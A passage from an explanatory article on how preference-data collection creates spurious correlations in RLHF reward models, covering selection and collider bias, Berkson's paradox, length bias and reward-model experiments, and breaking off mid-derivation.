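# How data collection creates spurious correlations in preference datasets

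## What is a preference dataset, and when is a correlation in it spurious?

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons between AI responses. Each record, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the response that a person or a judging model preferred. Developers of language models rely on this data because most people can pick the better of two answers, but nobody can write a formula for a good one. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward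 model scores highly.

The label in a preference pair correlates with many things besides the rater's reasons for choosing. For example, longer answers, answers with bullet points, or answers written by a particular model may win more often. Some of these correlations reflect what people want, while others exist only because of how someone assembled the dataset, and nothing in the records distinguishes the two kinds.

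### One pair, from prompt to training

For example, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took the prompts for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's public dataset of about 40,000 pairs, from two collections of real chatbot conversations, WildChat-1M and ShareGPT. They sampled general and science questions by topic and complexity, sampled coding and non-English questions by language, and removed unsafe material. Two different models from a pool of 17 then answered each prompt. (The model or person that wrote a response is its response source.) Three to five raters compared the two answers, judging one "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or declaring that neither was valid.

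After the rating, the team dropped any pair that even one rater had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, they kept the three ratings that agreed most, dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, and rounded the average. A pair whose average rounded to zero counted as a tie, meaning the two responses were rated equally good. Ties stayed in the public release, but the team left them out when training reward models. Other datasets replace the human raters with a judge model, an AI model that scores or compares responses. UltraFeedback, for example, used GPT-4.

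Lambert describes preference collection as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outsiders therefore learn about collection mostly from research releases, not from the datasets behind the leading commercial models.

Training then needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$:

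$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Developers fit the reward model by making the observed choices as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

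Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will pick the higher-scoring answer with probability 0.73. If the rater does, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and training shifts the model's parameters to narrow or reverse the gap. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same probability and losses, because only the difference matters. In this basic form, the loss also doesn't depend on the strength of the preference, so "much better" and "slightly better" produce the same loss. The chosen answer isn't necessarily good, either. As Lambert points out, both answers to a prompt can be wrong, and the label records only which one the rater preferred.

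The last step trains the policy. In the form that Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that a policy trained this way can also lower its loss by using any property that predicts the winner, even one nobody cares about.

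### A test for spuriousness

A feature is any measurable property of a prompt or response, such as length, correctness or tone. A correlation between a feature and the label is spurious if collecting the data differently would make it vanish or reverse, even though people's preferences stayed the same.

Some other definitions classify features as spurious, whereas the test used here classifies correlations. Moya and colleagues divide features into core ones, on which the preference depends, and spurious ones, which may predict the label in the training data without affecting the preference. For Lamparth and colleagues, a feature is spurious if it carries no further information about the true reward once the prompt and all the other features are given. These approaches can give different results from the test used here. Suppose raters mildly prefer short answers, but every pair in the dataset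 contains a long answer from a strong model and a short answer from a weak one. Length affects these raters' preferences, so it is not spurious by Moya and colleagues' definition. But longer answers win in the data, and that correlation would reverse if the two answers were equally good. A reward model that learned this correlation would favor longer answers, although the raters prefer shorter ones.

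### Three readings of one length correlation

Length is the easiest feature to measure and the one researchers have debated most. If the longer response wins in 70% of a dataset's pairs, at least three different explanations could account for it.

**Raters like longer answers.** If people want thoroughness and are willing to read for it, the correlation between length and preference will persist with other prompts, models and filters. It is then not spurious, even if the developer would prefer a terser product. But raters also often use length as a stand-in for other qualities, which saves them effort. For this reason, the instructions in the image-description experiment of *When More Words Say Less* (2026) warned participants that a long description might contain less information than a short one. Instructions are part of the collection procedure, so if such a warning changes the labels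 without changing anyone's tastes, the part of the correlation that disappears was spurious.

The same issue arises with judge models. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge answers that repeated the same text three times, which made them longer without adding information. These answers won less than half of their comparisons, while answers written to be more detailed won more often than ordinary ones. Length therefore seems to have helped answers with this judge mainly by adding information.

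**Longer answers happen to be more correct.** In this case, raters reward correctness, and length correlates with their preferences because the more correct answers are also longer. The correlation is spurious if short answers could have been just as correct, because including them in the comparisons would weaken it. It is not spurious if the task requires a longer answer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of length in RLHF, acknowledges that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise where it goes with informativeness. Depending on the task, longer answers can also be less correct. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), models that wrote longer answers added more speculative detail and made more factual errors, so a rater who checked every claim might prefer the shorter text.

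**The collection procedure made longer answers win.** In *Thinking Preference Optimization*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of mathematical solutions by labelling long reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1 "chosen" and short reasoning from a smaller model "rejected". No rater compared the solutions, and in 8,080 of the roughly 10,000 pairs both reached the same final answer. The team deliberately favored length to teach models to reason at greater length, but a procedure that favored length by accident could produce the same kind of records.

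### Why the readings look alike in the data

A finished record contains a prompt, two texts and a label. It does not contain the reason for the label. Take the simplest possible reward model, one that can see only which response is longer and gives that response a bonus $b$. With longer responses winning 70% of the time, its average loss is

$$-0.7 \log \sigma(b) - 0.3 \log \sigma(-b)$$

which is smallest at $b = \log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Adding the bonus cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.61. The calculation is the same whether the 70% came from taste, from correctness or from the way someone built the pairs.

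Training then shifts the policy toward responses that earn the bonus. At the optimum of the training objective, a response's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, the answers differ only in length, and $\beta = 0.5$. The trained policy will write the long version about 84% of the time, and a smaller $\beta$ raises this figure. If raters like long answers, that may be roughly what they wanted, but if the bonus came from the data collection procedure, the extra length benefits no one.

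Real reward models read the whole text, so in principle they can do better than this toy model. But to learn to reward correctness and not length, a model needs pairs in which the longer answer is not the more correct one, such as a short right answer against a long wrong one, or two equally correct answers of different lengths. When such pairs are rare, the data barely constrain how much weight the model gives to each feature. More data alone does not help much. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many reward functions explain the same preference data whatever the sample size, and Moya and colleagues add that more comparisons drawn from the same distribution do not remove the reliance on spurious features.

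Published datasets support this. Singhal and colleagues examined three whose labels came from very different sources: human judgements on long-form answers, upvotes on a technical forum, and an automatic scheme that prompted a model for better and worse replies. Preferred outputs tended to be slightly longer in all three. The difference is even smaller in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives an average of 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones. We can't tell from such averages which explanation is correct, or rule out a strong link between length and preference within some group of prompts.

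Even an experiment designed to address the problem can leave it partly open. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate. The higher-grade text was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so judging substance perfectly and counting words would have produced almost identical labels. The researchers then regenerated the weaker output in 300 pairs to make it the longer one, and asked the same lawyers to judge again. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

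A drop that large makes it hard to believe that the original labels reflected only the intended quality grades. The researchers decline to call it a pure length bias, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis and regenerating a text to hit a word count may also change its quality. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) faces the same difficulty but has no such intervention. Its models trained on curated data averaged about 340 words against the baseline's 152, longer answers won more often, and the study lists verbosity as a possible contributor that it could not exclude.

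### Common causes, and the decisions that create them

A feature and the label often correlate because of a confounder, a third variable that affects both, even if neither affects the other. In the correctness example, the strength of the response source could be a confounder, because a stronger model may write answers that are both longer and more accurate, and win the comparison for their accuracy. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), preference depended only on content, but a common cause made content and length correlate. A reward fitted by ordinary regression on estimated content and length gave length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect was zero.

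A trait of the raters can also be the common cause. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who tend to ask niche questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers more than other users do. Their expertise then affects both the texts that enter the dataset and the labels on them.

Each of these cases stems from a decision about how to collect the data. Selection is any step that determines which prompts, raters, pairs or labels enter the dataset, and four kinds of decision matter most. The choice of prompts determines which topics and aims the data cover, and whether people rate answers to questions they wrote themselves. Recruitment, screening and optional feedback determine whose preferences are included. The choice of responses to compare determines which features occur together, as when one model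 is both wordier and more accurate than its opponent. Filters determine which rated pairs remain, and may remove close calls and disagreements more often than easy cases. Selection can pass on the effects of a common cause, but it can also create a correlation between previously unrelated features if it depends on a common effect of both, known as a collider.

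## How can selection link two unrelated features?

Suppose a developer generates a large pool of responses. Half are correct, and half are polished, meaning they have clear prose and tidy formatting. The two features are unrelated, so the four possible combinations are equally common. To avoid paying raters to read junk, the developer removes every response that is neither correct nor polished.

Three kinds of response remain, in equal numbers: correct and polished, correct but plain, and wrong but polished. All the plain responses are correct because the screen removed the plain ones that were wrong, but only half of the polished responses are correct. Someone who saw only the kept responses would conclude that polished responses are more likely to be wrong.

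To put a number on this, let $C = 1$ for a correct response and $P = 1$ for a polished one, with 0 otherwise. In the full pool, a quarter of responses have both features, which is what chance predicts ($\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12$), so the correlation is 0. Among the kept responses, two thirds are correct, two thirds are polished and one third are both. Therefore

$$\operatorname{Cov}(C,P) = \tfrac13 - \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23 = -\tfrac19, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(C) = \operatorname{Var}(P) = \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac29, \qquad \rho = \frac{-1/9}{2/9} = -0.5$$

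The screen altered no response and nobody's preferences. It produced the whole correlation by removing one of the four combinations.

The correlation is stronger when the features are rarer. If a share $p$ of the pool is correct and a share $q$ is polished, independently of each other, the same screen gives a correlation of $-\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$. When 90% of responses have each feature, the screen removes 1% of the pool and the correlation is −0.1. When 10% have each, it removes 81% and the correlation is −0.9.

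A stricter screen that kept only responses that are both correct and polished would avoid the false correlation. Every remaining response would have the same value on both features, so both variances would be zero and the correlation would be undefined. But raters would never compare a correct answer with a wrong one, or a polished answer with a plain one, so their labels couldn't be used to estimate how much either feature matters to people. Both screens violate a condition called overlap, which requires every relevant combination of features to have some chance of appearing in the data.

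### The selection variable

We can draw the example as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Let $S = 1$ if a response enters the dataset and $S = 0$ if it does not. Arrows run from correctness and polish to $S$, since both affect whether a response passes the screen. No arrow connects correctness and polish. $S$ is a collider because the two arrows meet there.

The correlation appears only when someone conditions on the collider, which means looking only at cases where it takes a particular value. In most statistical work an analyst can choose not to do this, but a dataset leaves no choice because every record in it has $S = 1$. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, explains that developers want a model to learn $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of an outcome given the input, but it learns $P(Y \mid X, S=1)$ from the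 data.

A screen can link two features without measuring either directly. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) gives the example of a gene variant and smoking, which both cause heart disease but are otherwise unrelated. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to smoke, because something else must have caused their illness. A study of people taking a drug prescribed for heart disease would find the same link, even though the gene and smoking affect the prescription only through the illness. Similarly, a developer who keeps only responses above some overall quality score may link correctness and polish if both raise the score. Collecting more data through the same screen won't remove the link. Hernán and colleagues point out that correlations produced by causal structure, unlike chance correlations, don't shrink as a sample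 grows.

A confounder causes both features, whereas a collider is caused by both. For example, smokers are more likely to carry matches and to develop lung cancer, so matches and cancer correlate in the population. Among people with the same smoking habits, the correlation disappears. Restricting the data to one value of a confounder therefore removes the correlation it produces, whereas restricting the data to one value of a collider can create a correlation. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that bias can come from failing to condition on a confounder or from conditioning on a collider.

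If the confounder is the strength of the model that wrote each response, an analyst can repair the dataset by comparing only answers from the same model. Correlations caused by screening are harder to remove, because the analyst would need to know about the responses the developer threw away.

### Berkson's hospital patients

The effect is known as Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic. In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946), he criticised the practice of looking for links between diseases by comparing groups of hospital patients. Price and Wharton's *Taming Entanglement* (2025) credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with an earlier version from 1921.

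*The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic...* (Kraus, 1954) recounts Berkson's hypothetical study of whether gallbladder disease contributes to diabetes. A researcher compares hospital patients who have diabetes with those who have refractive errors (poor eyesight), and counts how many in each group also have gallbladder disease. The rates can differ between the two groups even if gallbladder disease is equally common among diabetics and people with poor eyesight outside the hospital.

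In a hypothetical population, 10% of people have gallbladder disease, regardless of their other conditions. Gallbladder disease puts 15% of the people who have it in hospital, diabetes 5% and poor eyesight 20%, each independently of the others. A diabetic with a healthy gallbladder has a 5% chance of being in hospital, and a diabetic with gallbladder disease has a chance of about 19%. Among hospitalised diabetics, 30% have gallbladder disease, compared with 15% of hospitalised patients with poor eyesight. Diabetes seldom leads to admission by itself, so many of the hospitalised diabetics are there because of their gallbladders.

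Kraus thought that Berkson's warning had made people too suspicious of hospital data. If a trait has no effect on admission, selection by admission will not link it to a disease. He imagined a population in which 60% of people smoke, whether or not they have lung cancer. If half of the lung cancer patients and 0.5% of everyone else are in hospital, and smoking makes no difference to admission, then 60% of each hospital group will also be smokers. Similarly, screening responses only for correctness, and for nothing related to polish, cannot make correctness and polish correlate.

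Kraus also noted that nobody had tested Berkson's assumption that having two diseases raises the chance of admission. Sackett later tested it with real patients in a 1979 study, summarised in Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias*. In random samples of the general population, respiratory disease and locomotor disease were almost unrelated, with an odds ratio of 1.06 (1 would mean no link). Among the people in those samples who had been in hospital during the previous six months, the odds ratio was 4.06.

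### When the link is positive, negative or absent

Sackett's hospital patients showed a strong positive link, while the screen for correctness or polish produced a negative one. What matters is how the two features combine to affect selection. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, derive the rule. For two yes-or-no features, it amounts to

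$$\text{OR}_{\text{kept}} = \text{OR}_{\text{pool}} \times \frac{s_{11}\, s_{00}}{s_{10}\, s_{01}}$$

Here OR is the odds ratio between the features, $s_{11}$ is the chance of keeping a response with both, $s_{00}$ is the chance of keeping one with neither, and $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ are the chances for responses with only one. If the fraction equals 1, selection doesn't change the odds ratio. This happens when the features' effects on selection multiply, for example when each feature doubles a response's chance of being kept.

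Applied to the pool of responses from the start of this section, the rule gives these results:

| Screen | Keeps, of those with both | Correct only | Polished only | Neither | Correlation among kept responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one feature required | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | −0.50 |
| Most responses with neither rejected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | −0.33 |
| Only correctness counts | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
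| Each feature doubles the chance | 80% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| Extra credit for having both | 90% | 30% | 30% | 30% | +0.25 |

A screen that favors both correct and polished responses doesn't always link the two features. The second and fourth screens both favor such responses, but only the second creates a link. An outsider can't work out what the link's sign or strength should be without the acceptance rate for each combination of features or a sample of the rejected responses.

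### Gender, dates and places in language models

In 2022, McMilin applied this analysis to the text used to train language models. The first of two studies started from Wikipedia biographies. A person's gender does not depend on their date or place of birth, but all three affect whether the person had the resources and recognition that lead to a Wikipedia entry. In McMilin's graph, arrows run from all three to this "access", and from access to selection into the dataset.

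McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, illustrates the idea with a guessing game. If you had to guess the gender of a random person born in 1801, you might as well toss a coin. If you also knew that the person had a Wikipedia page, you would do better to guess a man. Date and gender correlate in Wikipedia only if men's advantage in having a page changes over time. If men were three times as likely as women to have a page at every date, women's share of the biographies would stay the same. McMilin assumes that the advantage has shrunk.

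The test used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that predict missing words. McMilin gave them hundreds of simple sentences with the pronoun left out, each stating that somebody was, for example, a teenager in a certain year or country. The years ran from 1801 to 2011, and the countries were the ten highest and ten lowest in a World Economic Forum ranking of gender equality. Nothing in the sentences indicated gender, but the models gave female pronouns a higher probability for later years, with a correlation above 0.75. The results for countries were similar but seemed slightly weaker. In the second study, McMilin compared smaller and larger versions of both models and found no obvious trend with size.

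The second study also found that the larger RoBERTa relied on the learned link between date and gender only when the sentence left the pronoun's gender open. In one sentence, a doctor told a man about the doctor's own vacation, and the pronoun referred to the doctor. Changing the date at the start of the sentence shifted the model's probability of a female pronoun by about 14 percentage points. When the pronoun referred to the man instead, the shift was about 0.1 points.

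These experiments show that the models linked gender with date and place. McMilin inferred that selection caused the link, using an assumed graph based on "intuition and domain knowledge". McMilin came closest to testing this inference by comparing how strongly RoBERTa and BERT linked gender with the names of Reddit forums. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and BERT's did not. The link was five to ten times weaker in BERT, as expected if selection caused it. But RoBERTa also trained on more text from other sources, and some forum topics are not gender-neutral to begin with. McMilin called for more robust testing.

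Later work has extended the idea to other parts of language-model training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) bases its method on a graph in which the prompt is a collider and links learned during initial training carry over to later tasks. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points to routine cleaning of training text as a source of selection bias. For example, filters for toxic language may disproportionately remove text written in dialect.

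### Selection without a causal collider

So far, both features have been causes of selection. The philosopher Huw Price argues that this is only a special case. In *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, Price (2026) lines up the binary digits of $\pi$ and $e$, assuming the two sequences are unrelated. If we keep only the positions where the digits are not both 1, the pairs 00, 01 and 10 remain in equal proportions, and whenever one digit is 1 the other must be 0. The correlation is −0.5, the same as for correctness and polish, even though digits of $\pi$ don't cause anything. Price calls any variable that creates correlations when someone holds it fixed a "Correlator", and treats colliders as the most familiar kind.

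Selection can also act before the items exist, which Price calls preselection. For example, a developer might instruct a model to write equal numbers of answers that are correct and polished, correct but plain, and polished but wrong. Even if the developer discards nothing, correctness and polish will have a correlation of −0.5, because the instructions left out answers that are both wrong and plain. An outsider could not detect this selection by looking for a filter in the collection procedure.

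Price mainly aims to explain certain puzzling correlations in quantum physics as products of selection. This is a much bolder claim, but the arithmetic of the digits holds whether or not it is correct.

### Why the correlation does not survive an edit

Suppose 3,000 responses passed the original screen, of which 1,000 are plain and correct, 1,000 are polished and correct, and 1,000 are polished and incorrect. The polished responses are correct less often, but the polish doesn't cause the errors. If an editor removed the headings and smooth phrasing from every polished response without changing its content, 2,000 of the 3,000 responses would still be correct. Polishing the 1,000 plain responses wouldn't make any of them wrong either.

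This is what the missing arrow between correctness and polish means. According to Hernán and colleagues, if there is no arrow from one variable to another, intervening on the first would leave the second unchanged. Price likewise notes that in ordinary, non-quantum cases, taking control of the selected variables would destroy the correlation between them. Running the screen again after the edit would raise the share of correct answers to 100%, but only by discarding the 1,000 wrong answers, which are now plain as well.

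The correlation still predicts correctness among new responses that have passed the same screen, where every plain response is correct, but in the unscreened pool only half of the plain responses are. A policy's new responses haven't been screened, so if training taught it to avoid polish, its answers would become plainer but no more accurate. Whether a reward model would train the policy to avoid polish depends on the labels as well as on which responses the developer kept.

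## When does selection change what a reward model learns?

Suppose raters who care only about correctness label the responses that passed the earlier screen. A reward model trained on their labels may learn to reward correctness and ignore polish, or it may learn to penalise polish. The result depends on whether the selection was related to the labels and on how well the model can recognise correctness.

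### Selection on inputs and selection on labels

Let $L = 1$ if the rater prefers the first response in a pair, and let $S = 1$ if the pair enters the dataset. Selection is input-dependent if the chance of keeping a pair depends only on the prompt $x$ and the two responses. The screen is of this kind, because it ran before any rater saw a pair. In such cases

$$P(L=1 \mid x, y_1, y_2, S=1) = P(L=1 \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

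The screen changes how often each kind of pair appears, but not how raters label those pairs. A reward model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the raters' true rewards. With enough data, such a model still recovers the reward differences if the kept pairs vary enough to determine its parameters.

Label-dependent selection changes the probabilities themselves. If the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds among the kept pairs:

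$$\log\frac{P(L=1 \mid x,y_1,y_2,S=1)}{P(L=0 \mid x,y_1,y_2,S=1)} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \log\frac{P(S=1 \mid L=1,x,y_1,y_2)}{P(S=1 \mid L=0,x,y_1,y_2)}$$

The reward model learns the whole right-hand side, including the last term, which has nothing to do with anyone's preferences.

For example, suppose the raters' reward is 2 for correctness and 0 for polish, and they compare responses from an unscreened pool. A quality check then discards half of the pairs in which a plain response beat a polished one, on the assumption that these are likely mistakes. This adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the log-odds that a polished response beats a plain one. A reward model that has access to both features will learn a weight of 2 for correctness and 0.69 for polish. It will fit the kept labels perfectly, and ten times as much data would only make the estimate of 0.69 more precise.

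Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) prove in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that the probability of an outcome given the inputs is recoverable from selected data alone if and only if selection and outcome are independent once the inputs are fixed. To prove that recovery fails in the simplest case where selection depends on the label, they construct two worlds that produce identical selected data but have different true probabilities. In the polish example, the same records could have arisen without any discarding if raters really gave polish a weight of 0.69 and the pool of responses were slightly different. No estimation method can distinguish these two explanations without further assumptions. Randomising which pairs the raters see wouldn't help, because the discarding happens afterwards.

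Selection can depend on the label even if nobody uses the label to decide which comparisons to keep. Suppose half the raters are experts. When a correct but plain response is compared with a wrong but polished one, experts pick the correct one 90% of the time and the other raters 50%, so the average is 70%. If experts finish twice as many of their tasks, they supply two thirds of the labels, and the correct response wins 77% of the kept comparisons. Bareinboim and colleagues show when outside information can correct this kind of bias. Here the developer would need to record who is an expert, know that experts make up half of all raters, and have reason to assume that within each group, finishing a task is unrelated to the label. Weighting the two groups equally then gives 70% again.

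Rewards can sometimes be recovered even when selection depends on the label. If a logging fault loses 30% of the records in which the response shown second won, the first response's log-odds of winning rise by 0.36 in every pair. A reward model with a constant term for position would absorb this shift. Similarly, Bareinboim and colleagues cite a result that odds ratios can be recovered when selection depends only on the outcome, although probabilities cannot. The quality check did more damage because its discard rate depended on the label and polish together. Filters that keep a pair only if its raters agree also depend on the labels, and a later section derives their effect.

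The kind of selection in a dataset isn't always obvious. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers feedback that developers gather passively from users' behaviour. Some responses are more likely than others to draw a reaction, and silence doesn't necessarily mean dislike. The selection would be input-dependent if the chance of a reaction depended only on the text, but it is label-dependent if users react more readily when they are pleased.

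### How selection on inputs still does harm

The guarantee for input-dependent selection requires a correctly specified model. To see what happens without one, we draw random pairs from the screened responses. Raters again give 2 for correctness and 0 for polish.

When the two responses differ in polish, the plain one is always correct and its polished opponent is correct half the time. Against a correct opponent, the plain response wins 50% of comparisons. Against a wrong one, it wins $\sigma(2) \approx 88\%$. Overall it wins

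$$\tfrac12 (0.50) + \tfrac12 (0.88) \approx 69\%$$

A reward model whose only input is polish fits this rate by giving polish a weight of $-\log(0.69/0.31) \approx -0.80$. In the unscreened pool, where polish does not predict correctness, the same model would learn a weight of 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, as in the earlier length example, training a policy on the reward with weight $-0.80$ would raise its share of plain answers from 50% to 83%.

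Real reward models can often detect whether an answer is correct, though imperfectly. Suppose the model has an indicator of correctness that is right for 80% of responses. The best fit to the screened pairs then gives the indicator a weight of about 0.76 and polish a weight of about −0.62. The model keeps most of the penalty on polish because polish still helps predict correctness beyond what the indicator captures, and the penalty would disappear only if the indicator were always right.

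Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse the same problem in general form. They assume that a reward model usually cannot represent the true human reward exactly, so training finds the closest approximation on the responses in the dataset. As the policy changes, it writes different responses, for which another approximation would be closer, even if the original dataset were unlimited.

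Their remedy is to retrain the reward model, weighting each pair by how much likelier its two responses are under the current policy than under the model that wrote them. On a summarisation dataset and a chatbot dataset, this improved the final policy over standard RLHF. The method requires that the original model had some chance of producing every response the current policy might write. Language models meet this condition because they give every text a probability above zero. A hard screen does not meet it because it excludes some responses entirely, so reweighting cannot restore the wrong plain answers it removed.

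*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error that results when a policy's outputs differ from the reward model's training data. The bound combines the reward model's error on that data with a coefficient that grows as the policy produces more of the kinds of output that were rare there. A reward model can therefore do well on held-out pairs from its own dataset and still score a policy's outputs inaccurately when they differ from that dataset. The actual error may be smaller than the bound.

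### What has to hold for the labels to reveal preferences

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state conditions under which we can infer from a dataset how raters would label pairs they never saw. They use the terms of clinical trials, calling the prompt and two responses the treatment and the label the outcome. Each rater has a potential label for every possible pair, but the data contain only the labels for pairs the rater received.

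The first condition is consistency, which means that the recorded label is the one the rater would give to that pair. Another is no unobserved confounding, which means that what raters would say about a pair is unrelated to which pairs they receive. This second condition can fail when people write their own prompts, and the next section describes an experiment on it.

The third condition, overlap, would require every possible combination of a prompt and two responses to have some chance of appearing if it applied to whole texts. But any dataset contains only a tiny share of possible texts, and raters see most of those once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore add a condition they call latent sufficiency, which says that a text affects the reward only through a limited set of features, such as its correctness, tone and length. Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of those features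 in the prompt and both responses. If all these conditions hold, the average label for a new pair equals the average label among pairs in the data with the same features.

Even this weaker form of overlap is hard to satisfy. For instance, answers that are both complete and succinct are rare, because completeness usually takes space. The features that matter for the prompt also can't be left out, since summaries and stories have different ideal lengths.

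The paper acknowledges that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The screened responses lack overlap, but a model that measures both features perfectly can still recover the true weights from them. Correct plain and correct polished responses each win half of their comparisons with each other, so polish is worth 0. Correct polished responses beat wrong polished ones 88% of the time, so correctness is worth 2. This works only because the reward in the example is the sum of the values of the two features. If raters had a special dislike for answers that are both wrong and plain, the model could not learn it from the screened data, which contains no such answers.

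This list has no separate condition for labels that a developer discards after rating. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which uses comparisons to rank language models, includes one. It assumes that every pair of models has some chance of being compared on every prompt, and that a label's value does not affect whether it is missing. If either assumption fails, the data may not determine the ranking. A developer can guarantee the first assumption by choosing some comparisons at random, but this does not guarantee the second if someone later filters the labels.

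### An experiment with two quality features

Overlap can be partial, with two features varying separately in only a few pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, in which each response has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They replaced the original preferences with labels from a known reward, which was one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and broke ties at random.

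They then built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, choosing pairs so that the differences in the two scores had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The labeling rule was the same for all four sets, so this was purely input-dependent selection. The reward models did not receive the scores as input. They predicted the labels from representations of the text that a fixed language model, Llama-3-8B, had computed.

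Each model was tested on two sets of new pairs. In the first, the two features had the same correlation as in the model's training data. In the second, the response that scored higher on one feature always scored lower on the other, which gave a correlation of −0.8.

| Correlation in training | Pairs in which the features disagree (idealised) | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on reversed pairs |
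|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The second column comes from the paper's formula, $\tfrac12 - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which assumes normally distributed differences. This column explains the result because, as with length and correctness, the model needs pairs in which the features disagree to learn their weights, and there are few such pairs at a correlation of 0.9.

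Reversed pairs are harder even without the correlation, since the model trained on uncorrelated features lost about five points on them. The correlation caused the further drop from 64.5% to 57.8%. A developer who tested only on similar pairs would have seen a decline of just 1.7 points. The 0.6 condition is closest to ordinary practice, because the correlation between the two scores across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

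Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the decline as a statistical problem, not a failure of identifiability. Every relevant combination could still occur, so unlimited data would in principle have revealed the right weights. Raters following this rule would care about both features, but the models learned to trade them off badly.

### Two channels of spurious learning

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) derives how much weight training puts on a feature that raters ignore. It analyses direct preference optimisation of a log-linear policy, in which a response's probability is proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot \phi}$, where $\phi$ lists the response's features and $\theta$ their weights. Training this policy amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences between paired responses. The same mathematics applies to a reward model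 that adds up weighted features.

Take one causal feature $c$, which raters care about, and one spurious feature $s$, which they ignore. For each pair, let $d_c$ and $d_s$ be the winner's value minus the loser's. With the scale $\beta$ set to 1 and weights that start at zero, the loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where the margin $m = w_c d_c + w_s d_s$ is the score difference in favor of the winner. At the best fit, the average gradient is zero:

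$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(m))\, d_c\big] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(m))\, d_s\big] = 0$$

These equations have no simple solution in general. If the margins are small, however, $1-\sigma(m) \approx \tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{4}$, and the equations become linear:

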